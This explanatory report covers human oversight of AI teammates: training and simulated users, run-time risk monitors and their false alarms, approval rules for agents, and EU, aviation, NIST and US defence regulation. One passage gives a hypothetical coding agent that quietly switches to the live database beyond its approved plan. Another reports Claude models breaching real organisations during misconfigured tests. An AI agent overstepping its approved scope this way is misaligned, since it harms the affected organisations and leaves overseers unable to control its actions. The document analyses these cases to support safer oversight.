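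Simulated users are least reliable in the areas that matter most for controllability. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current models probably under-represent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the variety of real users. They therefore recommend simulated users for screening and early design work, not as a replacement for real participants. Their position paper doesn't test how closely simulated users match real ones.

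A simulated controller can still rule out a bad design. If a controller that never gets tired or distracted can't correct the landing sequence in time, a real one almost certainly can't either. Success proves much less, because a simulated controller programmed to catch 60% of errors will produce a controllability of about 0.60 however many times the simulation runs.

An airport can partly check its simulator by comparing how often controllers catch the assistant's mistakes there and in ordinary traffic. If they catch 99% of errors on simulated quiet afternoons but only 95% on real ones, the simulator makes them look more careful than they are. Similar rates would suggest that the simulator is realistic for quiet afternoons, but the airport would still be assuming that it is equally realistic for emergencies.

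### Training as a safety measure

Tests of the whole team can also show whether a safeguard works. Training is one possible safeguard, since a person who knows an AI teammate's weaknesses should be better at noticing its errors. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know an AI before a simulated surveillance mission.

The 60 participants each flew one aircraft in a video game while an AI flew another. Each human-AI pair had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. Identifying a weapon usually meant flying within its range and risking damage. The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's. Participants could let the AI choose its own priorities, set its priorities themselves, or steer it directly.

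One group first read a six-page document about how the AI worked and what it was good at. Another did a practice round with the AI. The control group learned only how to give the AI commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

| | Control | Document | Practice round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Questions about the AI's behaviour answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

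The three groups did not differ significantly in their scores or quiz results, and they were about equally aware of the situation during the game. But with only 20 people per group and such variable scores, the study could have missed a difference of 100 points.

Training changed how people used the AI. Both trained groups sent it to identify weapons more often, which moved the danger from the human's aircraft to the AI's tougher one. The control group gradually adopted the same strategy, so the groups differed most in the first two rounds. Those rounds may be the most relevant for safety, because a person in a rare emergency doesn't get four rounds to learn the strategy.

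Many people who had read the document gave the AI all the dangerous work and kept their own aircraft undamaged. Bowers and colleagues see this strategy as a drawback because it prevented high scores, but a commander who cared more about the pilot than about finishing early might prefer it. The practice group was more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities and reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation.

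Seven participants steered the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some failed the round. More human control made these teams less safe, so a test should also record what people stop doing while they supervise the AI.

The study leaves an important gap in the evidence about safety because the AI followed fixed rules, the researchers planted no errors for participants to catch, and participants lost only points for damage. To test training as a safeguard, researchers could give the AI an occasional dangerous fault and compare how many people in each group corrected it in time, especially the first time it happened.

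Training could include examples of the AI's mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

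People adjusted less than the examples warranted. If they had taken the success rate they saw as their own chance of winning, the best bids would have been about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents instead of the actual 6. Whether the AI had failed on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference. This experiment measured willingness to use an AI, so it can't show whether the examples helped anyone catch an error. But it suggests that trainers can't assume people will draw the right conclusion from a few demonstrated failures.

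### Where researchers have tested teams

Kargarnovin and colleagues searched five databases for research on human-AI teams from January 2015 to August 2025 and found 104 empirical studies that met their criteria. They sorted each study into one main setting:

| Setting | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| General teamwork, not tied to one industry | 22% |
| Gaming and entertainment | 19% |
| Aviation, military and defence | 12% |
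| Emergency response and public safety | 11% |
| Healthcare | 9% |
| Engineering and design | 8% |
| Supply chains | 6% |
| Transport and driving | 3% |
| Space | 2% |
| Other settings | 10% |

Aviation and defence, emergency response and healthcare together account for 32% of the studies, which Kargarnovin and colleagues take as a sign that research is moving towards high-stakes work. But they classified studies by the setting of the task or its intended use. A study in which students rescue victims on a screen could therefore count as emergency response, so the share of research done with professionals in real workplaces may be much smaller. There are also few studies in individual settings, with about nine in healthcare (9%) and about three in transport (3%).

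The review searched mainly for variations of "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so it probably missed experiments that used the word "automation" instead, as much of the research on pilots and industrial operators does. The review therefore shows how researchers who study human-AI teams choose their settings, but it may underestimate how much evidence exists on people supervising machines.

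Kargarnovin and colleagues did not formally appraise the quality of the 104 studies, because the methods varied too much for a single scoring system. A small experiment with a weak comparison therefore counts as much in their totals as a large, careful one. The most common subjects were performance (24 studies) and trust (15). Their definition of performance covers everything from productivity to recovery from failures, so the totals don't show how many studies measured whether people corrected an AI's wrong answer in time.

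## Can an AI teammate judge the risk of its own situation while it works?

Hazard analysis and testing identify which situations are more dangerous before a team starts work. During the work, someone still has to recognise when the team is in one. For example, a rule that brings in a second controller during fuel emergencies has no effect until someone notices the emergency. An AI teammate could help by estimating the risk as it works and acting more cautiously when the risk rises.

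The alternative is to always design for the worst case. In the landing example, this would mean paying for a second controller on 1,000 quiet occasions to protect the aircraft in 10 emergencies.

### A loop that runs during the work

Run-time risk assessment repeats four steps, sometimes many times a second:

1. Sense the situation.
2. Estimate the risk of carrying on.
3. Compare the estimate with a limit that people have set in advance.
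4. Continue, slow down, ask a person, or stop.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop like this for automated machines. The system tracks both its own abilities and its surroundings, because the same fault is more dangerous in some situations than in others. For example, a delivery robot with a weak side sensor could carry on along an empty corridor but would have to slow down near people.

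Asking a person works only if the system asks early enough. In a car with Level 3 automation, the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt this is practical, because the car's sensors may not detect things far enough ahead to give the driver time to understand the situation. Stopping isn't always safe either. If the landing assistant stops during a fuel emergency, the controller has to handle it alone.

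The team's current abilities can also determine what the AI is allowed to do. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a baler, a farm machine that presses hay into bales and can control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. Different companies may have built the two machines, so each carries a "conditional safety certificate" that specifies what it can guarantee under which conditions. The baler combines the guarantees that currently hold and sets, for instance, a maximum speed. Engineers write and check all the variants in advance, so the machines only have to select the one that applies. An airport could apply the same idea to people by letting the assistant delay aircraft without approval only while a second controller is on duty.

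### Estimating risk from the whole situation

Many systems estimate risk from motion alone. Time to collision, for instance, is the gap to the car ahead divided by how fast that gap is closing. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so the measure gives no warning even if the car ahead is about to brake for a pedestrian. A human driver would see the pedestrian and drop back.

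In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) try to give automated cars this kind of knowledge. Their method, situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts linked to it. These facts can include road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how road users affect one another. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021) contrasts this method with the usual techniques, which use the way other road users are moving to predict what they will do.

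Engineers build the network before the car goes on the road. During the drive, the software feeds sensor data into the network, updates the probabilities and rates the risk of the car's planned action. The car can then adjust its behaviour, for example by leaving a larger gap.

In the invented example below, the car ahead has a 2% chance of braking hard if nobody is waiting at a crossing and 30% if someone is. Based on the camera image, there is an 80% chance that someone is waiting, so the chance of hard braking is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%. Hard braking leads to a collision 1 time in 1,000 with the normal gap and 1 time in 10,000 with a larger one.

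| | Chance of hard braking | Collisions per million approaches, normal gap | Collisions per million approaches, larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Probably someone waiting | 24.4% | 244 | 24 |

If the limit is 50 collisions per million approaches, the car can keep the normal gap on an empty stretch but needs the larger one near the crossing. A car designed for the worst case would always keep the larger gap. The calculation also includes the camera's uncertainty about the pedestrian, so the car can drive more cautiously before that uncertainty is resolved.

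The estimate depends on the 2% and the 30%. If the engineers got either number wrong, or left out something that makes drivers brake, the estimate will be wrong without any sign of a fault. Schneider and colleagues say researchers still don't know how to identify all the relevant risk factors or combine them into a clear boundary between safe and unsafe.

Much of the motivation for these methods is performance. Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Schneider and colleagues work, applied the approach with Hitachi to mobile robots that share space with workers. It predicted that the robots would spend 20% less time moving when people and robots were heading in similar directions. This is the developer's own prediction, and it concerns speed, not injuries. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) also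 addresses run-time assessment for people beside robots, but emphasizes protecting the workers.

The effect of a wrong risk estimate depends on how the robot uses it. A robot that normally moves slowly and speeds up when its software rates the risk as low becomes less safe than it would be without the software if the software misses a danger. If the robot instead normally moves at a speed that is acceptable without the software, and slows down when the risk looks high, a missed danger leaves it no less safe unless people have come to rely on it slowing down.

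### When rain weakens a safeguard

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, calculate risk from the safeguards that stand between an ordinary event and an accident. They call these safeguards barriers. For a chain of barriers, the rate of accidents in a given state of the system and its surroundings is:

accident rate = event rate × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails × …

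In one of their examples, an obstruction appears in front of a self-driving car. The trained controller should deal with it, and if that fails, automatic emergency braking should override the controller. The braking is less likely to work the harder it rains, and it doesn't work at all if the radar has failed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car meets two obstructions an hour and the controller mishandles 1% of them. The limit is 2 collisions per 1,000 hours.

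| State | Chance that emergency braking fails | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 5% | 1 |
| Heavy rain | 30% | 6 |
| Radar failure | 100% | 20 |

The car can continue on a dry road. In heavy rain it exceeds the limit threefold, so it has to slow down until its braking is reliable enough. If the radar fails, it may have to stop, even though the controller is working as well as before.

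Hartsell and colleagues ran 600 simulations of a self-driving car and found a strong correlation between the estimated risk and collisions. Each calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the monitors that supply the data, which is fast enough to run while the car drives. But the correlation shows only that higher estimates go with more collisions, not that the estimates are accurate. If every estimate were ten times too low, the correlation would be the same, and the car would keep driving when the actual risk was over the limit.

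Multiplying the chances also assumes that the barriers fail independently under the conditions the software knows about. Suppose slush covers both the camera and the radar 1% of the time, and nothing on the car detects it. The controller then fails 50% of the time and the braking 90%, compared with 0.5% and 4% without slush. Their average failure rates are still about 1% and 5%, so the software estimates about 1 collision per 1,000 hours. The true figure is about 9, because slush makes both barriers likely to fail at the same time.

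### Noticing that the system has left its design domain

The engineers may never have prepared the system for slush on its sensors. Schneider and colleagues point out that a system can monitor its operational design domain if the designers have defined that domain explicitly. Instruments can easily check limits on wind speed or visibility. But part of a trained model's boundary lies where the training examples stop being a good guide, and nobody can write that part down as a list of limits.

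Researchers have tried to detect this hidden part of the boundary in two ways. One uses conditions such as fog to estimate how likely the model's current output is to be wrong. The other compares the current input statistically with the training data and treats a large difference as a warning.

According to Schneider and colleagues, the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would react too often. One remedy is to combine estimates from several moments, but this takes time. Suppose a monitor checks the landing assistant's input every 4 seconds, detects an unusual situation in 90% of checks, and raises a false alarm in 5%. If it must flag three checks in a row before it warns anyone, and the checks are independent, false alarms drop to about 1 in 8,000. But it detects only 73% of unusual situations within the first three checks, and its warning comes at least 8 seconds later,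 which is a fifth of the controller's 40-second budget. Successive checks of similar data are also unlikely to be independent, so false alarms would probably fall by less.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar input can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. An unusual but harmless mix of aircraft could set it off, while a jet that is short of fuel looks like any other jet on radar. If the pilot reports the shortage by radio and the assistant receives only radar data, comparing that data with past radar data won't reveal the emergency. Designers therefore have to check whether the monitor receives the information that distinguishes the dangerous situation before they evaluate its statistics.

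Schneider and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that a trained component will always work as intended, so safety should depend on other safeguards. They propose layers, with sophisticated risk estimates on the outside and a simple, conventionally built safeguard as the last defence. At the airport, the last layer could be an alarm that sounds whenever two aircraft come closer than a fixed distance. The alarm works the same way whether or not the traffic resembles the assistant's training data.

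### People and machines listing hazards together

A robot can respond only to hazards that its model of the world contains. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) tried to expand that model before the robot starts work. In their method, people and machines form both a red team, which attacks a plan to expose its weaknesses, and a blue team, which improves the plan.

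The robot's model consists of the states it can be in and the actions it can take. Each round of red teaming has three stages. First, the red team lists what could happen if the robot took each action in each state. Next, it questions the assumptions behind the actions, such as whether the robot can reach an action's starting conditions and whether the action will have the expected result. Finally, it asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this kind of work. The blue team revises the model after each stage.

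Sheetz and colleagues tested the method in eight settings, including a lunar habitat, household cleaning, and two scenarios inspired by films. After five rounds in each setting, they gave the models to a standard planning program with 50 tasks per setting. Each task began with randomly selected failures that the researchers had drawn from outside documents. The program found a safe plan for 350 of the 400 tasks, or 87.5%. The success rate ranged from 64% in a fictional nuclear attack to 100% in household assembly and repairs.

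They then used the results of the exercise to train two real robots to choose a response to each hazard. These responses closely match the last step of the risk loop. One robot stopped when a person playing an astronaut entered its workspace and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. The other slowed down when someone walked past and asked for supervision when it might hit a table.

| Robot and setting | Trials | Hazards handled safely |
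|---|---|---|
| Robot arm facility, as if in a lunar habitat | 7 | 7 |
| Humanoid robot, as if in a household | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 10 (83%) |

The robots dealt with every hazard they recognised. The failures occurred because the software identified some hazards by colour, and the lighting changed how colours looked to the camera. With only 12 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

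The experiment tested less than the method's name suggests. The red team was mainly a scripted chatbot. The blue team was ChatGPT and one of the researchers, who narrowed ChatGPT's many suggestions to between two and five at each stage. No robot or independent expert took part in the discussion, although Sheetz and colleagues want to recruit independent experts in future. The experiment also didn't compare the method with an ordinary hazard analysis by people.

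In a longer test with a Mars mission, the planner's success levelled off around the sixth round, when the exercise began to repeat itself. The model may have become good enough for those tasks, but a chatbot with a fixed set of questions can also stop producing new ideas while some hazards remain unidentified. The planning results have a similar limit. A plan counts as safe if it works inside the model, but an action that a real robot relies on may not work.

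### What a monitor's mistakes cost

The robots failed at recognition, and an airport can calculate what that kind of failure would cost. Suppose a monitor looks for signs of a fuel emergency and calls in the second controller when it finds them. Ten emergencies cause 4 units of harm in total without the second controller and 1 unit with one. If the monitor recognises 90% of them, the expected harm is:

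0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

The monitor therefore achieves 90% of the possible improvement. But suppose it also raises an alarm on 5% of the 1,000 quiet occasions. It then produces 50 false alarms and 9 true ones, so 85% of its alarms are false. Most are false because there are a hundred times as many quiet occasions as emergencies, even though a false alarm is unlikely on any one quiet occasion.

The second controller would interrupt other work 59 times and find nothing wrong 50 times. Ignoring an alarm would usually have no consequences, while answering it would always take effort. The controller might start finishing the current task first, or dismiss the alarm after a glance at the screen. A less sensitive monitor could then be safer, as in this invented comparison:

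| | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 90% | 80% |
| Quiet occasions flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Alarms | 9 true, 50 false | 8 true, 10 false |
| Harm if the controller answers every alarm | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Share of true alarms answered in time | 70% | 95% |
| Harm at that response rate | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The sensitive monitor looks better when the software is tested alone, but worse once a person has to respond to its alarms. With these numbers, it would be the better choice only if the controller answered more than about 84% of its true alarms in time. The airport would have to measure response rates over weeks of ordinary work, because everyone would probably give their full attention to the first few alarms in a short trial.

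A better signal can avoid the trade-off. A pilot's recorded declaration of an emergency should produce very few false alarms, and the monitor then has to detect only undeclared emergencies. An automatic response can also help if it is as easy and harmless as slowing down, because a false alarm then doesn't take up anyone's attention.

### The same command on a test copy and a live system

AI agents that do software work face a less visible version of the problem. These agents use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions on a computer. Developers often give them a test copy of a system, in which mistakes do little damage. The same command can have very different effects on the live system that customers use:

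| Command | On a test copy | On the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old orders | The developer restores the copy | The company may lose real orders for good |
| Email every user | Messages go to dummy addresses | Customers get messages that nobody can recall |
| Restart the database | A few tests fail | The shop stops taking orders |

An agent's permissions should depend on which system it is working on as well as which command it is running. A company might let it delete records in a test copy but require approval on the live system. This rule works only if the agent, or the software that enforces the rule, can identify which system the agent is working on.

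The act-or-ask rule gives an idea of how certain an agent would have to be before acting without asking. Suppose deleting live orders causes a loss of 100,000 units, asking a developer causes a loss of 10, and the developer always knows which system the agent is on. The agent should ask unless the chance that it is on the live system is below 10 / 100,000, or 0.01%. A file labelled "test" can't justify that much confidence, because someone may have copied it from another machine or forgotten to update it.

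It is safer to make the agent's judgement unnecessary. If its account can open only the test copy, a command it sends to the live system by mistake will fail. The developers can check this in advance without predicting what the agent will do.

Even in a deliberate test, the assumed context can be wrong. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, the company's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. An attack in a closed test environment should harm nobody, but the misconfiguration exposed real organisations. A rule that allows riskier actions during tests would still have relaxed the limits. Testers therefore need to check the barrier between the test and the outside world separately, and stop the test if the barrier fails.

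### When the agent changes its own plan

A person who oversees an agent also has to know what it will do next. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Members of a team have shared awareness when their views of the situation are similar enough for them to work together.

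*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared awareness is harder to maintain with an agent that revises its own plans. The usual theory assumes that team members correct misunderstandings as they exchange information, so they come to understand the task more similarly over time. But an agent can revise its understanding of the task faster than a person can follow. Its first steps can also commit the team to a direction, so a small early misunderstanding may grow.

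For example, a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow report in a test copy of a shop's database and approves its plan. The copy has too little data to reproduce the problem, so the agent decides to run the report on the live database. The developer and the agent still have the same goal, and the developer sees sensible progress messages, but only the agent's plan now includes the live database. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", in which the person seems to agree with the agent but has lost control of how it makes decisions.

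The risk from small changes grows with their number. If each revision has a 2% chance of including something the developer would have rejected, and the chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 revisions does (1 − 0.98²⁰). A developer who reads only the final result may never notice the unwanted change.

The agent may also change between tasks. Lou and colleagues mention updates to the model, new instructions, access to more tools, and stored memories of earlier work. Any of these can make a person's knowledge of the agent outdated, as updates did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

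Their paper is a commentary with no experiment, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. Human colleagues change their plans too, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability limit how far a person will depart from what the team expects. An agent may have an advantage here because software can record every change of plan, which few people do. But a fast agent produces a long record, and the agent's own summary of it may be fluent but wrong.

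Lou and colleagues recommend that people give an agent authority in stages. The agent would need new approval before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or passes part of the work to outside tools or systems. In the example, the agent would have to stop for approval before connecting to the live database, even if the developer had not noticed the change of plan.

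Too many approval requests, like too many alarms, make people stop paying attention. A developer who has to approve every file the agent opens will soon approve requests without reading them, including the one about the live database. If the agent asks only before the few steps that extend the task or can't be undone, the developer has time to read what has changed since the last approval.

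## What do laws and official rules require when the context of use changes?

Just as a developer can make an AI agent ask for new approval before it goes beyond its original task, the law could require an organisation to reassess an AI teammate before using it in more dangerous conditions. The EU's AI Act contains detailed rules of this kind, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In aviation and defence, other rules apply instead.

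### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider (usually the company that developed it) specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. This includes the context and conditions of use. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) warns that a company could accidentally make its system high-risk if its contracts and advertising aren't consistent.

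Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding which emergency call gets the next ambulance.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only provides convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, if a fault in an infusion pump's AI could deliver ten times the intended dose, the maker couldn't avoid the high-risk class by calling the AI a convenience.

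Article 6(3) exempts some systems with an Annex III use if they pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

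A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and must register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers think (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

A narrow task can still have high stakes. Transcribing emergency calls might look procedural, but a wrong address in the transcript could send an ambulance to the wrong street. The provider therefore has to consider the possible harm as well as the type of task.

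### When a user changes the purpose

Suppose a company sells software for scheduling routine patient transport, such as trips to dialysis, which isn't a high-risk use. An ambulance service then starts using the software to rank emergency calls, which Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk. Under Article 25, the ambulance service becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. These include assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements before using it this way, though the service could do this assessment itself for this category.

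The original company knows much more about the software. Since the July amendments, it has to give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and ways the system can fail. But this duty doesn't apply if the company clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The ambulance service could then be responsible for an assessment without the information it needs.

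Systems that are already high-risk need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change in the intended purpose even if the software stays the same.

### Oversight that fits the situation

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The measures must address risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from the intended purpose.

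Under Article 14, the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it, and halt it "in a safe state". The article sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch or the time they must have.

In the landing example, the controller would have to catch 99.9% of the assistant's errors in a fuel emergency to keep the average harm per error as low as in quiet traffic. Probably no airport could comply if "commensurate" meant this, but a second controller might be enough if it only meant adding some protection when the risk rises. The wording doesn't specify how much protection is enough, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

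For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But this rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it's disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong identification can be very serious in those settings, so a more sensitive context doesn't always bring stricter oversight.

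### When the duties start

The amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, so Article 14 will not bind anyone in December 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including staff knowledge of AI, and the first bans |
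| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; separate AI requirements for machinery |

The Act already requires AI providers and organisations that use AI to support their staff's understanding of AI, considering "the context the AI systems are to be used in". Since July, the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

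High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the exemption depends on design, a company could keep using an older high-risk system in harder conditions within the same intended purpose without losing the exemption.

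The Act doesn't cover AI that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But according to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, such AI comes within the Act's scope when someone uses it for another purpose. For example, if a fire service borrows a military search robot after an earthquake, the fire service should make sure the robot complies with the Act.

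### European aviation

For most purposes, the AI Act applies to civil aviation through that sector's own safety law. Annex III of the Act lists road traffic but not air traffic. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight. The July amendments extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law.

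EASA's 2024 concept paper, a guidance document, divides human-AI teaming into two levels. In cooperation (Level 2A), the AI helps a person achieve that person's goal, and the designers decide beforehand how the two divide the tasks. In collaboration (Level 2B), the person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they work. Collaboration requires good communication and a shared understanding of the situation.

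The paper asks designers of teaming systems to prepare for abnormal situations. The AI should be able to identify the problem, explain its diagnosis, suggest a solution and describe the likely consequences. If a person makes a poor decision under time pressure, the AI should notice, alert the person and help.

EASA's levels depend on how the human and the AI share the work, so an emergency can change the level. The landing assistant is at Level 1 while it only makes recommendations. Under the working agreement described earlier, it could delay other aircraft by itself during a fuel emergency, which would move it to Level 2. If the airport still limited it to recommendations during the emergency, it would stay at Level 1, even though the stakes would rise just as much.

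EASA is still preparing more formal rules. It published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, the consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described the next issue of its concept paper as "proposed".

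Even before these AI rules apply, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 covers planned changes to the people, procedures and equipment that provide an air traffic service. The service provider must notify its oversight authority and assess the safety of the change before putting it into operation. A new procedure for using the landing assistant in fuel emergencies would need this assessment. But if controllers gradually start relying on the assistant in emergencies without a new procedure, nobody may realise that a change has happened.

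### The US framework for AI risk

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary method that any organisation can use. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the whole organisation, while the other three apply to particular AI systems. Most users start with mapping, which begins with establishing the context.

An airport would describe the assistant's purpose, its users, the conditions they work in, the relevant laws, and what could go wrong. It would also record what the assistant can't do and how people will oversee it. This information would help the airport decide whether to go ahead. It would then measure the assistant's performance in conditions similar to actual use, and plan how to override it or switch it off if it behaves inconsistently with its purpose.

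NIST advises organisations to repeat the mapping as the context and the system change. An airport that followed this advice would reassess the assistant before using it in fuel emergencies, even if the software and the controller's authority stayed the same. But airports don't have to follow it. The framework also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two airports could map the same emergency and reach opposite decisions.

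NIST is revising the framework. The White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to an online note to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). These changes have little bearing on the landing assistant. A profile for critical infrastructure is more relevant. It will guide operators towards specific risk management practices, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page dates its concept note to April 2026.

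### US rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a US government explanation that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, operational contexts and even functions of the same weapon.

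The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. So moving the same weapon to a very different environment can require new approval.

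This procedure can be lighter when there is little time to respond. Some human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment don't need the senior review. This exemption fits the earlier argument for letting a ship's defences act alone when a person can't respond in time, but it also makes good testing more important.

The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No replacement seems to have appeared publicly by early October, so the 2023 version is probably still current.

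NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and that Bloomberg reporters saw. The guidance envisages a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. These statements could both be true, because the guidance describes a possible future and the official was describing current practice.

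In October 2026, the department also issued a memorandum on counter-drone systems, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memorandum, once a counter-drone system has passed a weapons safety review, the armed services may not review it again for the same setup and "use case" unless a significant change has introduced a new danger. Officials must also treat delays in approval as an operational risk. These rules account for the harm that delays can cause, but reviewers could miss a new danger if they define a "use case" too broadly.

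### Who must reassess the landing assistant?

Suppose an airport has approved the assistant for routine traffic and now wants controllers to use it in fuel emergencies. The rules would give different answers:

| Rules | Who reassesses it | When | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if its general rules applied to the assistant | The provider, or a user that becomes the provider | Before use for a changed purpose that triggers the high-risk duties | No, those duties start later |
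| EU air traffic rules | The organisation that runs the air traffic service | Before it puts a planned change into operation | Yes |
| EASA's AI guidance | The organisation seeking approval | Before approval, with further checks on data from use | No |
| NIST framework | The organisation that chose to use the framework | When the context changes | No, it is voluntary |
| Directive 3000.09, for a comparable change to a weapon | Defence officials | Before fielding, if the environment is substantially different | Yes, for US weapons, unless a new version replaces it |

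In the EU, the air traffic rules are the clearest on this question, although they were not written specifically for AI. They place the duty on the organisation that knows how its controllers will use the assistant. But that organisation also needs to know how the assistant performs in emergencies, and the supplier may be the only one with that data.

Under the AI Act's approach, the answer would also depend on how the supplier described the assistant's intended purpose. If the description included emergencies, the supplier should have assessed them before selling the assistant. If it excluded them, a controller who used the assistant in an emergency would be violating the instructions, but the supplier should still have considered this as foreseeable misuse. If the description read only "recommends landing sequences", the supplier and the airport could each claim that assessing emergencies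 was the other's job.

### The dispute over classifying by intended use

The main argument for classifying systems by intended use is predictability. A supplier knows what it plans to sell, but can't know everything customers will do with it. Classifying by intended use lets the supplier work out its duties before the first sale, and lets a regulator check the system before anyone gets hurt. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as described in Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

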